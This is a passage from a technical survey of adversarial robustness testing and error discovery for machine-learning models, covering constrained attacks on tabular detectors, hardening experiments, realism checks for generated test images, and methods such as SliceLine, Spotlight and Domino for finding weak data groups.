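FENCE changes the column where the gradient is largest and then updates the columns tied to it so that the rules still hold. Chernikova and Oprea distinguish constraints in the raw data from those created by calculating features from that data. Their example of the second kind is four features that must sum to 1. If the features are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the attack raises the first to 0.5, the others must fall by a total of 0.1, and whoever writes the update has to decide which ones fall.

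MoEvA2, the evolutionary attack by Simonetto and colleagues, uses penalties instead. The user writes each rule as a formula that measures how badly a record breaks it, and the total violation is one of the quantities the search minimizes. PGD's impossible botnet record had 1,260 bytes in total, but its other two columns multiply to 1,323, so the penalty could be the difference, 63. A record of 11, 120 and 1,320 has no penalty. In the loop above, FENCE would replace lines 5 and 6 with a gradient-based change followed by a repair. MoEvA2 would drop the test on line 7 and add the violation to the score on line 9.

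Penalties are often easier to write, since recognising a broken rule takes less knowledge than fixing it. However, MoEvA2 can be very slow. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured 36 seconds per malware example for MoEvA2 and 0.95 seconds per botnet record for FENCE, but the data and models were different, so these times don't show which is faster.

Penalties may also help by letting an attack pass through invalid records on the way to a valid one. MoEvA2 can do this, unlike an attack that repairs every step. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) first tried to keep every intermediate record valid, but some inputs sat in small, isolated groups of valid records, and the attack could not move far from them. They had more success when they let the attack run freely and repaired the result at the end.

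### Experts, data and agents as authors of modules

An engineer who knows network protocols can write rules that a programmer would miss. In one example from the 2020 study of constrained domains by Sheatsley and colleagues, an attack on a record of UDP traffic changes the service from TFTP to FTP, which runs only over TCP. The repair therefore changes the protocol to TCP and sets every column that a TCP record can't use to zero. But experts are expensive, and they too can fail when the data is complicated.

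The 2021 study mined such rules from data with an algorithm by Leslie Valiant. The algorithm starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes each one that a real record breaks. Suppose the data contain only SSH over TCP, DNS over TCP, DNS over UDP and NTP over UDP. One possible rule is "the protocol is TCP, or the service is DNS or NTP", which forbids SSH over UDP. No record breaks this rule, so the algorithm keeps it, along with a similar rule against NTP over TCP.

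The number of values a rule may list for each column affects which rules the algorithm learns. If a rule can list only one service, every candidate rule in this example breaks on some record, and the algorithm permits SSH over UDP. If a rule can list two, the algorithm finds both correct rules but becomes sensitive to gaps in the data. Had the data contained no DNS over TCP, it would have forbidden that legitimate traffic. Sheatsley and colleagues call a set of rules sound if every record it accepts is valid. They prove that rules with the longest lists are sound only because they accept nothing except the training records. Shorter lists generalise better to new records but let some invalid ones through.

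They chose the shortest lists, to give the attacker as much freedom as possible, and learned 5,330 rules for network traffic and 1,995 for phishing sites. Even these loose rules rejected up to 82% of the records that PGD produced. Rules learned from the training data alone rejected 1.7% of genuine network records in the test data, so a small share of the "invalid" results were probably valid.

In one phishing experiment, repairing PGD's records to satisfy the domain's constraints restored 34% of model accuracy, and Sheatsley and colleagues concluded that constraints make a model more robust. Their 2020 study had concluded the opposite, partly because an attacker who controlled only five random columns still succeeded about half the time, even on the attack records that the model recognised most confidently. Success began to drop clearly only when the attacker controlled about 12 of the 41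 columns or fewer.

The 2021 study's counting method helps reconcile the two results. If the repair could not make a record valid within its budget, the study counted the model as correct. This happened with about 40% of PGD's phishing records, because PGD changes many columns at once and so breaks many rules. A second attack in the same study changed one column at a time, and the repair succeeded on nearly all of its records. The 34% therefore reflects PGD's unsuitability for tables more than the protection that rules give against a better attacker.

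Mining time also grows exponentially with the number of columns, though only in proportion to the number of records. The botnet data in TabularBench have 756 columns. To keep the time manageable, the 2021 study cut its network data from 41 columns to 11, and the model's accuracy fell from 77% to 70%.

Language-model agents might reduce the work of writing modules. The closest evidence comes from a related task, writing an attack for a given defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that gives an agent a published image defence and its code and asks it to produce images that defeat the defence. The agents broke many defences written as teaching exercises but far fewer of those in real research code. Tramèr and colleagues had said no one could automate this kind of work, so even partial success matters. Models have since become much better at long programming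 tasks, so the 2025 results are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

An agent that is good at breaking defences may not be as good at writing domain rules. A program can confirm that a defence is broken by checking that the change to the input is small enough and the model's answer is wrong, but there is no such check for a validity rule. An agent judged only on attack success rate will score better with rules that are too loose. Testing rules against genuine records reveals only those that are too strict, so someone who knows the domain still has to look for missing rules.

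### Where the shared interface leaks

One objection to the middle design is that its loop is practical only when there are few possible edits. A sentence may have a few hundred. In a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, moving each value up or down gives 301,056 edits, and the loop would have to run the model once for each in a single step. PGD finds a direction for all the values with one gradient calculation. For images and speech, a core that only tries edits one by one loses the main advantage of the general attacks.

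Gradients don't fit well with text either. At minimum, TextAttack needs a model that takes text and returns an output, but HotFlip, one of its 16 attacks, also needs access to the inside of the model because it uses gradients to choose replacement words. With program files, no gradient reaches the file itself. BPDA would need a smooth function that resembles the feature calculation, and it is hard to imagine one for extracting the list of libraries that a program file imports.

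For inputs of variable length, the module also has to supply the measure of perturbation size. PGD adds a perturbation of the same length as the input, but inserting a word or a network packet changes the length, so the *L*2 distance between the original and the altered input has no obvious meaning. TextAttack instead measures the number of edited characters or the share of changed words.

A reasonable solution is to make parts of the interface optional. A module could use gradients to rank its edits where the model provides them, as HotFlip and FENCE do, and try edits directly where it doesn't. The validity checks, the query count and the final report would stay the same. This keeps much of the benefit of a shared core, but each optional part adds code to test, and users have to find out which parts their model supports.

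Shared reports can also mislead by making unlike results look comparable. URET allowed three edits to a domain name and three to a program file, but an edit to a name replaces one character, while an edit to a file may compress the whole program. Robust accuracy "under three edits" therefore means something very different in each case.

Finally, every module depends on the core being maintained. Owotogbe and colleagues estimate that a robustness tool has about a 30% chance of still being active five years after its first code change. If a shared core is not updated for new versions of PyTorch, its text, table and malware modules could all stop working at once. The domain knowledge is safer in a plain form that another core can read, such as a word list or a file of equations.

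## Whether unrealistic test inputs give the right answer

Writing and enforcing validity rules is worth the effort only if invalid inputs give worse results. A detector trained on PGD's impossible botnet records might still resist real botnets, for example, and a score based on impossible records might still be roughly right. The TabularBench results were discouraging about such scores. Other researchers have studied training on invalid inputs, the scores those inputs produce, and whether people can recognise what a test generator has drawn.

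### Hardening models on cheap attacks

Dyrmishi and colleagues trained models on unrealistic attacks and tested them against realistic ones, a process they call hardening. Within each task, both kinds of attack supplied the same number of training examples. The realistic attacks took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long per example, so even a moderately good result for the unrealistic ones would be useful.

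The text models were copies of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained on film reviews, tweets or news articles. DeepWordBug, the attack that takes little computation, misspells influential words and turns "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy". The realistic attacks, TextFooler and PWWS, substitute synonyms, as in "faintly executed comedy". That phrase is not very realistic, but an automatic proofreader filtered out only 7.3% of TextFooler's successful attacks, compared with 87.4% of DeepWordBug's, so the misspellings would seldom get past a spelling check.

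PGD and FENCE were compared on neural networks that detect traffic from three different botnets. None of the records PGD generated obeyed the rules of the data, and all of FENCE's did.

The malware detector was a random forest that used 24,222 features from Windows program files. The realistic attack, AIMED, edits the file itself and then runs it to check that it still works. PGD needs gradients, which a random forest doesn't have, so Dyrmishi and colleagues ran it on a neural network trained for the same task and added the resulting examples to the forest's training data. They also tried MoEvA2, with and without its validity rules.

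The table gives accuracy under the realistic attack, in per cent. The unrealistic attack is DeepWordBug for text and PGD for the rest. Realistic hardening used TextFooler for text, FENCE for botnets and AIMED for malware.

| Task | Attack in the test | No hardening | Cheap hardening | Realistic hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.49 | 9.34 | 17.72 |
| Film reviews | PWWS | 12.22 | 19.57 | 27.51 |
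| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.56 | 19.20 | 43.21 |
| Offensive tweets | PWWS | 18.45 | 28.01 | 44.95 |
| News topics | TextFooler | 16.07 | 17.29 | 26.14 |
| News topics | PWWS | 32.37 | 39.87 | 45.72 |
| Neris botnet | FENCE | 0.00 | 100 | 100 |
| Rbot botnet | FENCE | 84.85 | 100 | 100 |
| Virut botnet | FENCE | 70.84 | 100 | 100 |
| Malware | AIMED | 76.25 | 76.83 | 95.24 |

On text, training on misspellings gave between 12% and 56% of the improvement that training on synonyms gave. Training on TextFooler also helped against PWWS, which was not used in training, so the models had learned more than how to resist TextFooler.

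On botnets, PGD worked as well as FENCE with about an eighth of the computation. In the study's text, one figure is slightly different, at 99.70%, and PGD is 0.7 points ahead. PGD also harmed ordinary detection less. On Virut, the AUC (50% for guessing) fell from 80.0% to 78.8% with PGD and to 71.9% with FENCE.

The perfect scores call for some caution. They cover only botnet records, so a detector that flagged almost everything would also score 100%, and AUC wouldn't reveal this because it doesn't depend on the alarm threshold. The Rbot detector had an AUC of only 63.5% to begin with. FENCE also relies on gradients, and Dyrmishi and colleagues didn't try a gradient-free search on the hardened botnet detectors.

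PGD barely helped the malware detector, and MoEvA2 made it very slightly worse, even though every example from the version with rules satisfied those rules. Rules about features can't guarantee that a working program with those features exists. The gain from AIMED may be partly illusory, because AIMED changed 266 features in every example and the forest could have learned to recognise that pattern. The malware tests had no second realistic attack with which to check this, as the text tests had with PWWS.

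### Direction, distance and shared features

Dyrmishi and colleagues looked for properties that would explain these differences. The most useful is direction. If $d_c$ is the change made by the cheap attack and $d_r$ the change made by the realistic one, the cosine similarity between them is

$$\cos(d_c, d_r) = \frac{d_c \cdot d_r}{\lVert d_c\rVert\,\lVert d_r\rVert}$$

The similarity between the two attacks' directions is 1 when they push an input the same way and 0 when they push it at right angles to each other. Another measure, aggressiveness, is the distance an attack moves the input divided by the distance from the original input to the nearest example that the model correctly places in the attack's target class.

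Suppose PGD adds 3 to a record's connections and 4 to its bytes, measured on a common scale, while a realistic attack adds 4 and 3. Both changes have length 5, and their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. If the nearest normal record is 10 away, both attacks have an aggressiveness of 0.5.

| Task | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness, cheap | Aggressiveness, realistic | Benefit of cheap hardening |
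|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | Partial |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | Partial |
| Neris botnet | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | Full |
| Rbot botnet | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | Full |
| Virut botnet | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | Full |
| Malware, PGD | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | Almost none |

The direction in which an attack changes inputs distinguishes malware from the other domains, but it doesn't distinguish the full benefit on botnets from the partial benefit on text. Aggressiveness is a poorer guide. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe the two botnet attacks as similarly aggressive, but FENCE moved records about four times as far as PGD on two of the three botnets, and training against PGD still gave full protection.

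The features that each attack changed help explain the botnet result. PGD changed every column it was allowed to, mostly by small amounts, while FENCE changed only a few. Both made their largest change to the same column, the number of bytes sent from port 443, which botnets often use. Training on PGD's records therefore taught the model to rely less on the column that FENCE needed. The attacks in the malware experiment overlapped less. MoEvA2 changed only features that record how often each byte value occurs, while AIMED also changed features that describe which system functions a program imports.

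Text has no comparable columns, so the study looked at where the altered sentences fell in the model's last hidden layer. DeepWordBug's sentences clustered in a few places, while TextFooler's were more scattered. For positive film reviews, TextFooler's score on a measure of spread was 72% higher. Two attacks can move sentences in similar directions on average but cover different amounts of the layer's space, which would explain the partial benefit.

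In the malware experiment, PGD's changes were tiny compared with AIMED's, so we can't tell whether PGD failed because its examples were unrealistic or because its changes were too small. AIMED's average change of 42.26 may also be misleading. The published table lists a standard deviation of 629 next to MoEvA2's average of 0.02, which is impossible for 1,500 values that can't be negative. The 629 presumably belongs to AIMED, in which case a few enormous changes account for much of its average.

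Generating more unrealistic examples didn't help. Four times as many misspelled sentences from DeepWordBug left the text models well short of those trained on TextFooler, and raising the number of malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference. The text comparison gave both attacks about the same computing time, since four DeepWordBug examples take 0.60 seconds and one TextFooler example takes 0.70. On malware, 6,000 PGD examples take 12 seconds at the measured speeds and 1,500 AIMED examples take almost 19 hours, so PGD could have produced far more examples in the same time. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if unrealistic examples don't help in small numbers, they never will. A fourfold increase can't prove "never", but the flat results suggest that the extra examples kept covering the same parts of the input space.

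Measuring direction requires some realistic examples, from an existing attack or from past incidents. A tester who has a few could compare their directions with those of PGD's examples before producing thousands more. Six comparisons are too few to show how similar the directions have to be, and low similarity is probably more informative than high similarity.

### Two opposite verdicts on an intrusion detector

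Invalid inputs can also make a score too high or too low. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) introduced AURORA in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*. The tool runs several attacks on a tabular model and discounts implausible results. They tried it on one network intrusion detector built with CatBoost, which combines many decision trees. The detector used just four features: the bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the state of the connection. Its accuracy without attacks was 99.7%.

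Protocol and state are categories, and the table stores each as a group of columns with a 1 in the correct column and 0 in the others. HopSkipJump treats these columns as ordinary numbers. In its altered records, some connection-state columns held values as high as 247,739. Silva and colleagues therefore made constrained versions of HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack, which repair the record after the attack finishes. They round the byte count and set the largest value in each group of category columns to 1 and the rest to 0.

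They also included A2PM, an attack designed for tables, which *Adaptative Perturbation Patterns* (2022) introduced. A2PM learns patterns from each class of record. *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification* (2023) explains that these patterns store the range of values in single columns and the combinations of values that occur across several. If one class contains only TCP connections that ended in a reset and UDP connections that stayed open, A2PM can swap one combination for the other, but it won't combine UDP with a reset, which UDP doesn't have. It keeps altering a record until the model misclassifies the record or the attack reaches a limit, such as the 15 rounds in *An Adversarial Robustness Benchmark for Enterprise Network Intrusion Detection* (2024). The attacker has to know the features but not the model's internals.

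The table gives results for 1,000 records when any wrong answer counted as a success. The discounted column applies AURORA's penalty for implausible inputs.

| Attack | Misclassified (%) | After discounting (%) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2PM | 89.2 | 89.2 | 0.17 |
| HopSkipJump, constrained | 42.9 | 42.9 | 196 |
| HopSkipJump, unconstrained | 81.8 | 0.12 | 193 |
| Boundary Attack, constrained | 9.4 | 10.2 | 422 |
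| Boundary Attack, unconstrained | 68.8 | 0.10 | 420 |
| ZOO, either version | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2 |

A2PM was both the most damaging attack and by far the fastest. One likely reason is that it stays within the learned patterns throughout, whereas the constrained HopSkipJump searches among invalid records and can lose its success in the final repair. (Repairing at the end worked better for Sheatsley and colleagues, but with different attacks and data.)

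The value of 10.2 for Boundary Attack must be a mistake. AURORA's discount can't raise a rate, so it can't turn 9.4 into 10.2. The published table of right and wrong answers shows 94 changed predictions in 1,000, which supports the 9.4.

Everything in the third column depends on how Silva and colleagues define plausibility. They measure the distance *D* between the original and the altered record, adding a scaled distance for the numbers to a count of changed category columns. The threshold is

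$$T = 2C + \sum_{j} \lvert \mathrm{median}(X_j) \rvert$$

where *C* is the number of categorical features and the sum runs over the numerical ones. Switching a category changes two columns, one from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. With two categorical features, *T* comes to about 4.03, so nearly all of it is the allowance for changing both categories. A record beyond the threshold counts for less. With $x = D - T$, the discount factor is

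$$\begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \le 0 \\ 1 - 0.9\,x/T & \text{if } 0 < x \le T \\ T \,/\, \big(20\,(x - T/2)\big) & \text{if } x > T \end{cases}$$

For the unconstrained HopSkipJump, *D* was 147.22, which gives a factor of about 0.0014 and reduces 81.8% to 0.12%. The constrained version's distance of 4.0 was just below the threshold of 4.05, so the penalty did not apply. If the rule had allowed one change of category instead of two, the threshold would have been 2.05, and the 42.9% would have fallen to about 6%. Nobody tested the threshold against an expert's view of what real traffic looks like.

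AURORA then combines the results into a score from 0 to 100. The score is 100 minus the average of the discounted misclassification rate, the discounted success rate of attacks that aim for one particular answer, and the relative loss of accuracy. The standard score averages over all attacks, while the worst-case score uses the most successful ones.

| Attacks in the test | Standard score | Worst-case score |
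|---|---|---|
| Suited to tables (A2PM and the constrained versions) | 65 | 13 |
| Unconstrained versions | 83 | 73 |

A tester who ran only the unconstrained HopSkipJump and ignored validity would report a misclassification rate of 81.8%, almost twice that of the constrained version. After AURORA discounts the impossible records, the same test yields scores of 83 and 73, which count as "very robust" and "robust" on its scale, although A2PM shows that the detector is neither. The raw 81.8% is close to A2PM's 89.2%, but the tester could not have known that from the impossible records.

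The scores are high because AURORA treats an attack that found nothing plausible as evidence that the model is safe. It would be better to report that the test was unsuitable, and Silva and colleagues warn against judging the model by these two scores. The penalty also doesn't apply to the loss of accuracy, which accounts for nearly all of the 27 points missing from the score of 73, so impossible records still determine most of the deduction. The standard score is also inflated because it averages in ZOO, which didn't fool the detector on any record. Without ZOO, the published results give roughly 54 instead of 65.

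This covers only one detector, which has unusually few features. AURORA's validity check covers the format of each category but not relations between columns, so AURORA has only A2PM's learned combinations to stop a UDP record from ending in a reset. Nobody sent the altered traffic, so even A2PM's 89.2% is evidence of plausible records, not of working attacks.

### When people look at the pictures

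Whether a test image is valid and whether it keeps its original label depend on what people see in it. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, paid 220 people to check both. In their study, an image is valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels, even if that isn't the original label.

They compared five test generators, programs that alter an input until a classifier gets it wrong:

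- DeepXplore brightens or darkens the picture, or covers small patches of it.
- DLFuzz adds faint noise to the pixels.
- Sinvad and Feature Perturbations change numbers inside a network that generates pictures.
- DeepJanus traces a digit as a set of curves, moves the points that control them, and draws the digit again.

The tasks were MNIST digits, photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset, and ImageNet. Every digit started as a 5 and every ImageNet picture as a pizza. Each generator produced 100 pictures for each digit task and 20 for ImageNet, except DeepJanus, which produced none for ImageNet because it could not represent a pizza. Two people labelled each picture, and Riccio and Tonella discarded pictures if the two disagreed about whether they were valid. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of pictures that people found valid, and the second is the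 percentage of valid pictures that kept their label.

| Generator | MNIST | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| Sinvad | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | – |

DeepJanus uses the most explicit domain knowledge of the five, since it works with the strokes of a digit. On MNIST, 93% of the valid pictures kept their label, but on house numbers only 9% did. Working with strokes suits MNIST, whose digits are pale strokes on black that a set of curves can describe almost completely. House numbers have colours, backgrounds and neighbouring digits, and DeepJanus reduced them to black-and-white outlines. Of the 76 house numbers on which people agreed, only about four were both valid and still a 5. For the others, there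 was no proof that the classifier had made a mistake.

DLFuzz uses no specific knowledge of digits or pizzas, yet at least 96% of its pictures were valid in every task. Small changes generally leave a picture recognisable, which is the assumption behind the *L*∞ box. DeepXplore also edits pixels, but fewer of its pictures were valid because its changes are larger and sometimes turned a digit almost completely white or black. Pixel edits test only pictures close to the originals, so they provide less variety. Riccio and Tonella consider such edits more relevant to security than to ordinary use.

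Sinvad had the opposite problem. Its images of house numbers were convincing, and 90% were valid, but they usually showed a different number from the original. If a 5 has become a 1 and the classifier outputs "1", the test counts a correct answer as an error. Across all five generators, only 38% of the valid house numbers kept their label.

People disagreed about the validity of roughly a quarter of the house numbers, so the small, blurred photographs are part of the problem. The ImageNet results are based on very few pictures. Sinvad's 60%, for example, is six of the ten pictures on which people agreed.

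### Checkers that learn what normal looks like

Paying people to inspect every test is expensive, so researchers have tried to learn a validity check from data. Riccio and Tonella examined two such checkers, DAIV and SelfOracle, both based on a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE has an encoder network, which compresses a picture into a short list of numbers called a latent vector, and a decoder network, which rebuilds the picture from that list. Training on a set of pictures makes the VAE good at rebuilding similar ones, so a large difference between an input and its rebuilt version suggests that the input is unlike the training data.

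SelfOracle sets its limit by fitting a statistical curve to the errors on the training pictures and choosing a value that only a small share of genuine pictures, one in 10,000 in this study, should exceed. DAIV also needs wrong pictures, such as clothes when the task is digits, and picks the limit that best separates them from the genuine ones.

On average, the checkers agreed with people 78% of the time. A rule that accepted every picture would have averaged about 88%, because most of the pictures were valid. People rejected 95 pictures in total. SelfOracle caught 29 of these but also rejected 107 that people accepted, while DAIV caught 40 and rejected 216 that people accepted.

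Many of these errors occur because "unusual" and "invalid" are not the same. MNIST backgrounds are perfectly black, so DeepXplore's slightly grey ones were hard to rebuild, although people could still read the digits. On ImageNet, both checkers accepted every picture, including some of Sinvad's that people saw as a jumble. The training photographs are so varied that the VAE had learned to rebuild almost any texture, even if the textures didn't form an object. Neither checker tests whether the label is still correct, so a clearly drawn 1 that began as a 5 and is still labelled 5 would pass.

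A later checker, described in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025), again relies on people for the difficult cases. The researchers worked with a company whose software looks for faults in power lines. The company had photographs from South Korea and wanted to know how well the software would work in Canadian weather, so it used a diffusion model to add rain, fog and snow. After people inspected the results, only 54.2% of the pictures in the final dataset counted as valid. Ordinary labellers could spot a white-out or unrealistic snowflakes, but only the company's experts could tell whether a cracked insulator was still cracked in the altered picture.

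Ghobari and colleagues calculate 13 measures of similarity between each altered picture and its original, including a VAE's error, and train a small classifier on them. A person then labels some of the pictures the classifier is unsure about, and the classifier is trained again. Given the same number of human labels, the classifier was right 97% of the time on average. Using many measures improved accuracy by 15% over using a VAE's error alone, and having a person label doubtful cases added another 7.5%.

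Reaching 99% accuracy required people to label 43% of the power-line pictures and 82.1% of a public set of altered CIFAR-10 pictures. These figures count human labels as correct, so the classifier was still wrong on about 5.6% of the altered CIFAR-10 pictures it classified without human help.

### Better generators and lost labels

Newer generative models produce much better images than the ones behind Sinvad, and could in principle replace hand-written knowledge of a domain. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared three types under the same search: a VAE; a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones; and Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that takes a written description of the image.

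The search worked as follows:

1. Take a latent vector whose picture the classifier labels correctly.
2. Make 25 variants by adding random noise to the vector, and draw their pictures.
3. For each picture, subtract the classifier's highest confidence in any wrong class from its confidence in the expected one.
4. Stop if any result is negative, because the classifier has then changed its answer.
5. Otherwise keep the ten lowest, combine and alter them to make new variants, and repeat from step 3, up to 250 times.

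The search also kept each number in the vector within the range seen for that generator. In all, 364 people judged the pictures. The table shows how many of 100 starting attempts with larger search steps ended in a usable failure, meaning one that was valid and kept its label.

| Pictures | VAE | GAN | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 36 | 42 | 12 |
| House numbers | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 | 37 |
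| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 | 23 | 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 15 | 44 | 63 |

Simple generators were better for digits, and diffusion was much better for photographs of objects. The study claims that diffusion kept up to 32 times as many labels as the GAN on CIFAR-10, but its results are 37 for diffusion and 5 for the GAN, a ratio of about seven. With larger steps, the search changed the classifier's answer for at least 97% of the starting pictures whichever generator it used, so a count of raw failures would have hidden most of the differences in the table.

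The search itself may be part of the problem. It rewards any picture that moves the classifier away from "nine", and one easy way to do that is to draw something closer to a four, especially with a generator that has learned to draw fours. Diffusion is also slow. It took about two seconds to generate an ImageNet picture, compared with 0.02 seconds for the GAN, and each round of the search needs 25 pictures.

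*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) limits how far the generator's latent vectors can stray, to keep its pictures closer to typical ones. On MNIST, people accepted 11 of 25 tests (44%) as examples of the original class without the limit, and 80% with a moderate limit. Only two people judged the tests, and the best setting varied between datasets. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026), people report separately whether the original label still fits, how realistic the picture looks, and whether they are unsure, so that a realistic appearance does not hide a changed label.

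*DILLEMA* (2025) uses a diffusion model and a language model to alter existing photographs. People checked 300 altered ImageNet pictures and found only one that no longer matched its label. In driving scenes, the road was preserved in 98.9% of the cases on which people agreed and other vehicles in all of them, but pedestrians in only 11 of 13. If a test requires the car to brake for a pedestrian who is no longer in the picture, it will wrongly record a failure when the car drives on.

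## Whether general search finds faults that experts did not list

Most of the tools so far take an input and alter it until the model fails. Debugging also means finding out which kinds of input it fails on, and tests written by experts cover only the weaknesses they thought of. General methods search a set of labelled examples for groups in which the model makes unusually many errors, and a person then works out what the members of each group have in common. (Coverage-guided testing, another general method, looks for inputs that activate unused parts of a network.)

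### Conditions on the columns of a table

In a table, a group is the set of rows that meet one or more conditions, such as "female" and "has a PhD". Each yes-or-no column can be fixed at yes, fixed at no or ignored, so 20 such columns give about 3.5 billion possible combinations. Tiny groups also have extreme error rates by chance, so a search for the highest error rate alone would return one or two rows that the model happened to get wrong.

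Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, weigh a group's error against its size. For a table of *n* rows and a group *G* of |*G*| rows, with $\bar e$ for the average error in the table and $\bar e_G$ for the average error in the group, the score is

$$\alpha\Big(\frac{\bar e_G}{\bar e}-1\Big)-(1-\alpha)\Big(\frac{n}{|G|}-1\Big)$$

The first bracket grows as the group's error rises, and the second grows as the group shrinks. The weight α sets the balance between them. The whole table scores zero. SliceLine reports only groups that score above zero and have a minimum number of rows, usually 1% of the table in the experiments.

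Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of 10,000 rows, and on 20% of a group of 200. The group's error rate is four times the average, and the full table is 50 times larger than the group. With α at 0.95, the usual value in the experiments, the score is 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 49, or 0.40, so the group counts as a problem. With α at 0.94, the score is −0.12 and the group no longer counts. In a Python version of SliceLine, the documented default α for *Slicefinder* is 0.6, which gives the group a score of −17.8. Even if the model got all 200 rows wrong, the group would score −8.2, so a search for small groups needs a higher α than the default.

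Adding a condition can only remove rows from a group, so once a group is too small, SliceLine skips every more specific version of it. It also skips groups that can't beat the best scores found so far. Neither shortcut changes the result, so a full search is certain to find the groups with the highest scores. On a table of 32,561 people and 14 columns, the search never took more than 68 seconds. On larger tables with many correlated columns, Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop at three or four conditions per group.

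SliceLine needs only the model's errors, so it works with any architecture. But the data must include the column that matters. If a loan model fails on applications from one branch office and the table has no column for the branch, the search can at best find something that correlates with the branch. The experiments measured speed and the effect of the settings, but not whether the groups it found led anyone to a bug.

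### Searching a network's last layer

Pictures and sentences have no such columns. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, search the network's last hidden layer instead. This layer turns each input into a vector from which the network calculates its answer, and similar inputs tend to have similar vectors. The method works as follows:

1. Run the model on labelled examples and record each one's vector $x_i$ and loss $\ell_i$.
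2. Start with a sphere wide enough to include all the vectors. Examples at its centre have a weight of 1, and the weight falls to zero at the edge.
3. Move and shrink the sphere to raise the weighted average loss, while keeping the total weight above a minimum *m*.
4. Reduce the recorded losses of the examples inside, and repeat to find another group.

With μ for the centre of the sphere and τ for how sharply the weight falls, the search solves

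$$\max_{\mu,\tau}\; \frac{\sum_i k_i \ell_i}{\sum_i k_i}, \quad k_i=\max\{1-\tau\lVert x_i-\mu\rVert^2,\,0\}, \quad \sum_i k_i \ge m$$

The minimum keeps the sphere from shrinking around a single bad example. For a sample of 20,000 Amazon reviews, d'Eon and colleagues set it at 5%, or 1,000 reviews. The first group they found contained many reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently labelled negative because it had been trained only on English. Sorting the reviews by loss would not have revealed this, because the reviews with the highest losses were mostly mislabelled, such as a complaint with a top rating.

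Spotlight did less well on a question-answering model, where it found little beyond two difficult topics. That model produces a vector for each word, and it was unclear which one should represent a whole question. On chest X-rays, Spotlight found a group of images with a letter "R" at the side and another with very high contrast, but these patterns were also easy to see among the worst individual errors. d'Eon and colleagues, who are not radiologists, say they may have missed what the images in other groups had in common. A general search can therefore find groups without domain knowledge, but users may need an expert to interpret them.

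### Finding groups and naming them

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a separate network to compare inputs. For photographs this is CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures to give a picture and a matching description similar vectors. Domino converts every input to a vector and clusters inputs whose vectors, correct labels and predictions are similar. A cluster whose labels and predictions disagree is a group of errors. To name it, Domino averages the vectors in the cluster, subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, and picks the phrase whose vector best matches the remainder. For example, if a bird detector reports birds in empty skies, the name should be something like "sky".

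Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a model and a planted group on which the model did poorly. The data were photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. The researchers planted each weakness by making a subgroup rare in the training data, linking the correct answer to something irrelevant, or adding wrong labels to one subgroup. Domino recovered the planted group in 36% of the combinations, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. On photographs, it ranked the group's name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on how the weakness was planted.

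Some of the planted weaknesses copy documented ones. For instance, models trained to detect collapsed lungs have learned to detect the chest drain used in treatment, and often miss the condition in patients without a drain.

The improvement depends less on captions than the design suggests. For models trained on photographs, CLIP's vectors worked no better than those of BiT, an image network trained without text. Both beat the classifier's own last layer by nearly 15 percentage points, measured by the share of a group's ten top-ranked members that belonged to the planted group. The gap was much smaller when the classifier relied on an irrelevant clue, probably because its last layer then has to represent that clue.

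| Method | What it assumes about the data | What it needs from the model |
|---|---|---|
| SliceLine | Labelled rows, with columns that describe the weak group | Errors only |
| Spotlight | Labelled examples of any type | Losses and one last-layer vector per example |
| Domino | Labelled examples, and a network that links this type of data to text | Predictions only |

For X-rays and brain recordings, Domino used networks trained on medical data paired with doctors' reports, so it is much like the shared core with domain modules described earlier.

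A miss in these tests isn't always a failure, because a trained model may have other weak groups that nobody planted. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by using simple computer drawings. In one example, a model must say whether a drawing contains a square, and its training labels are wrong whenever the drawing also contains a circle. The models in the experiments were right about 99% of the time outside the planted groups and almost never inside them. Since Plumb and colleagues know every weak group, they can count false alarms as well as misses. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) reuses their benchmark to compare a newer method with theirs.

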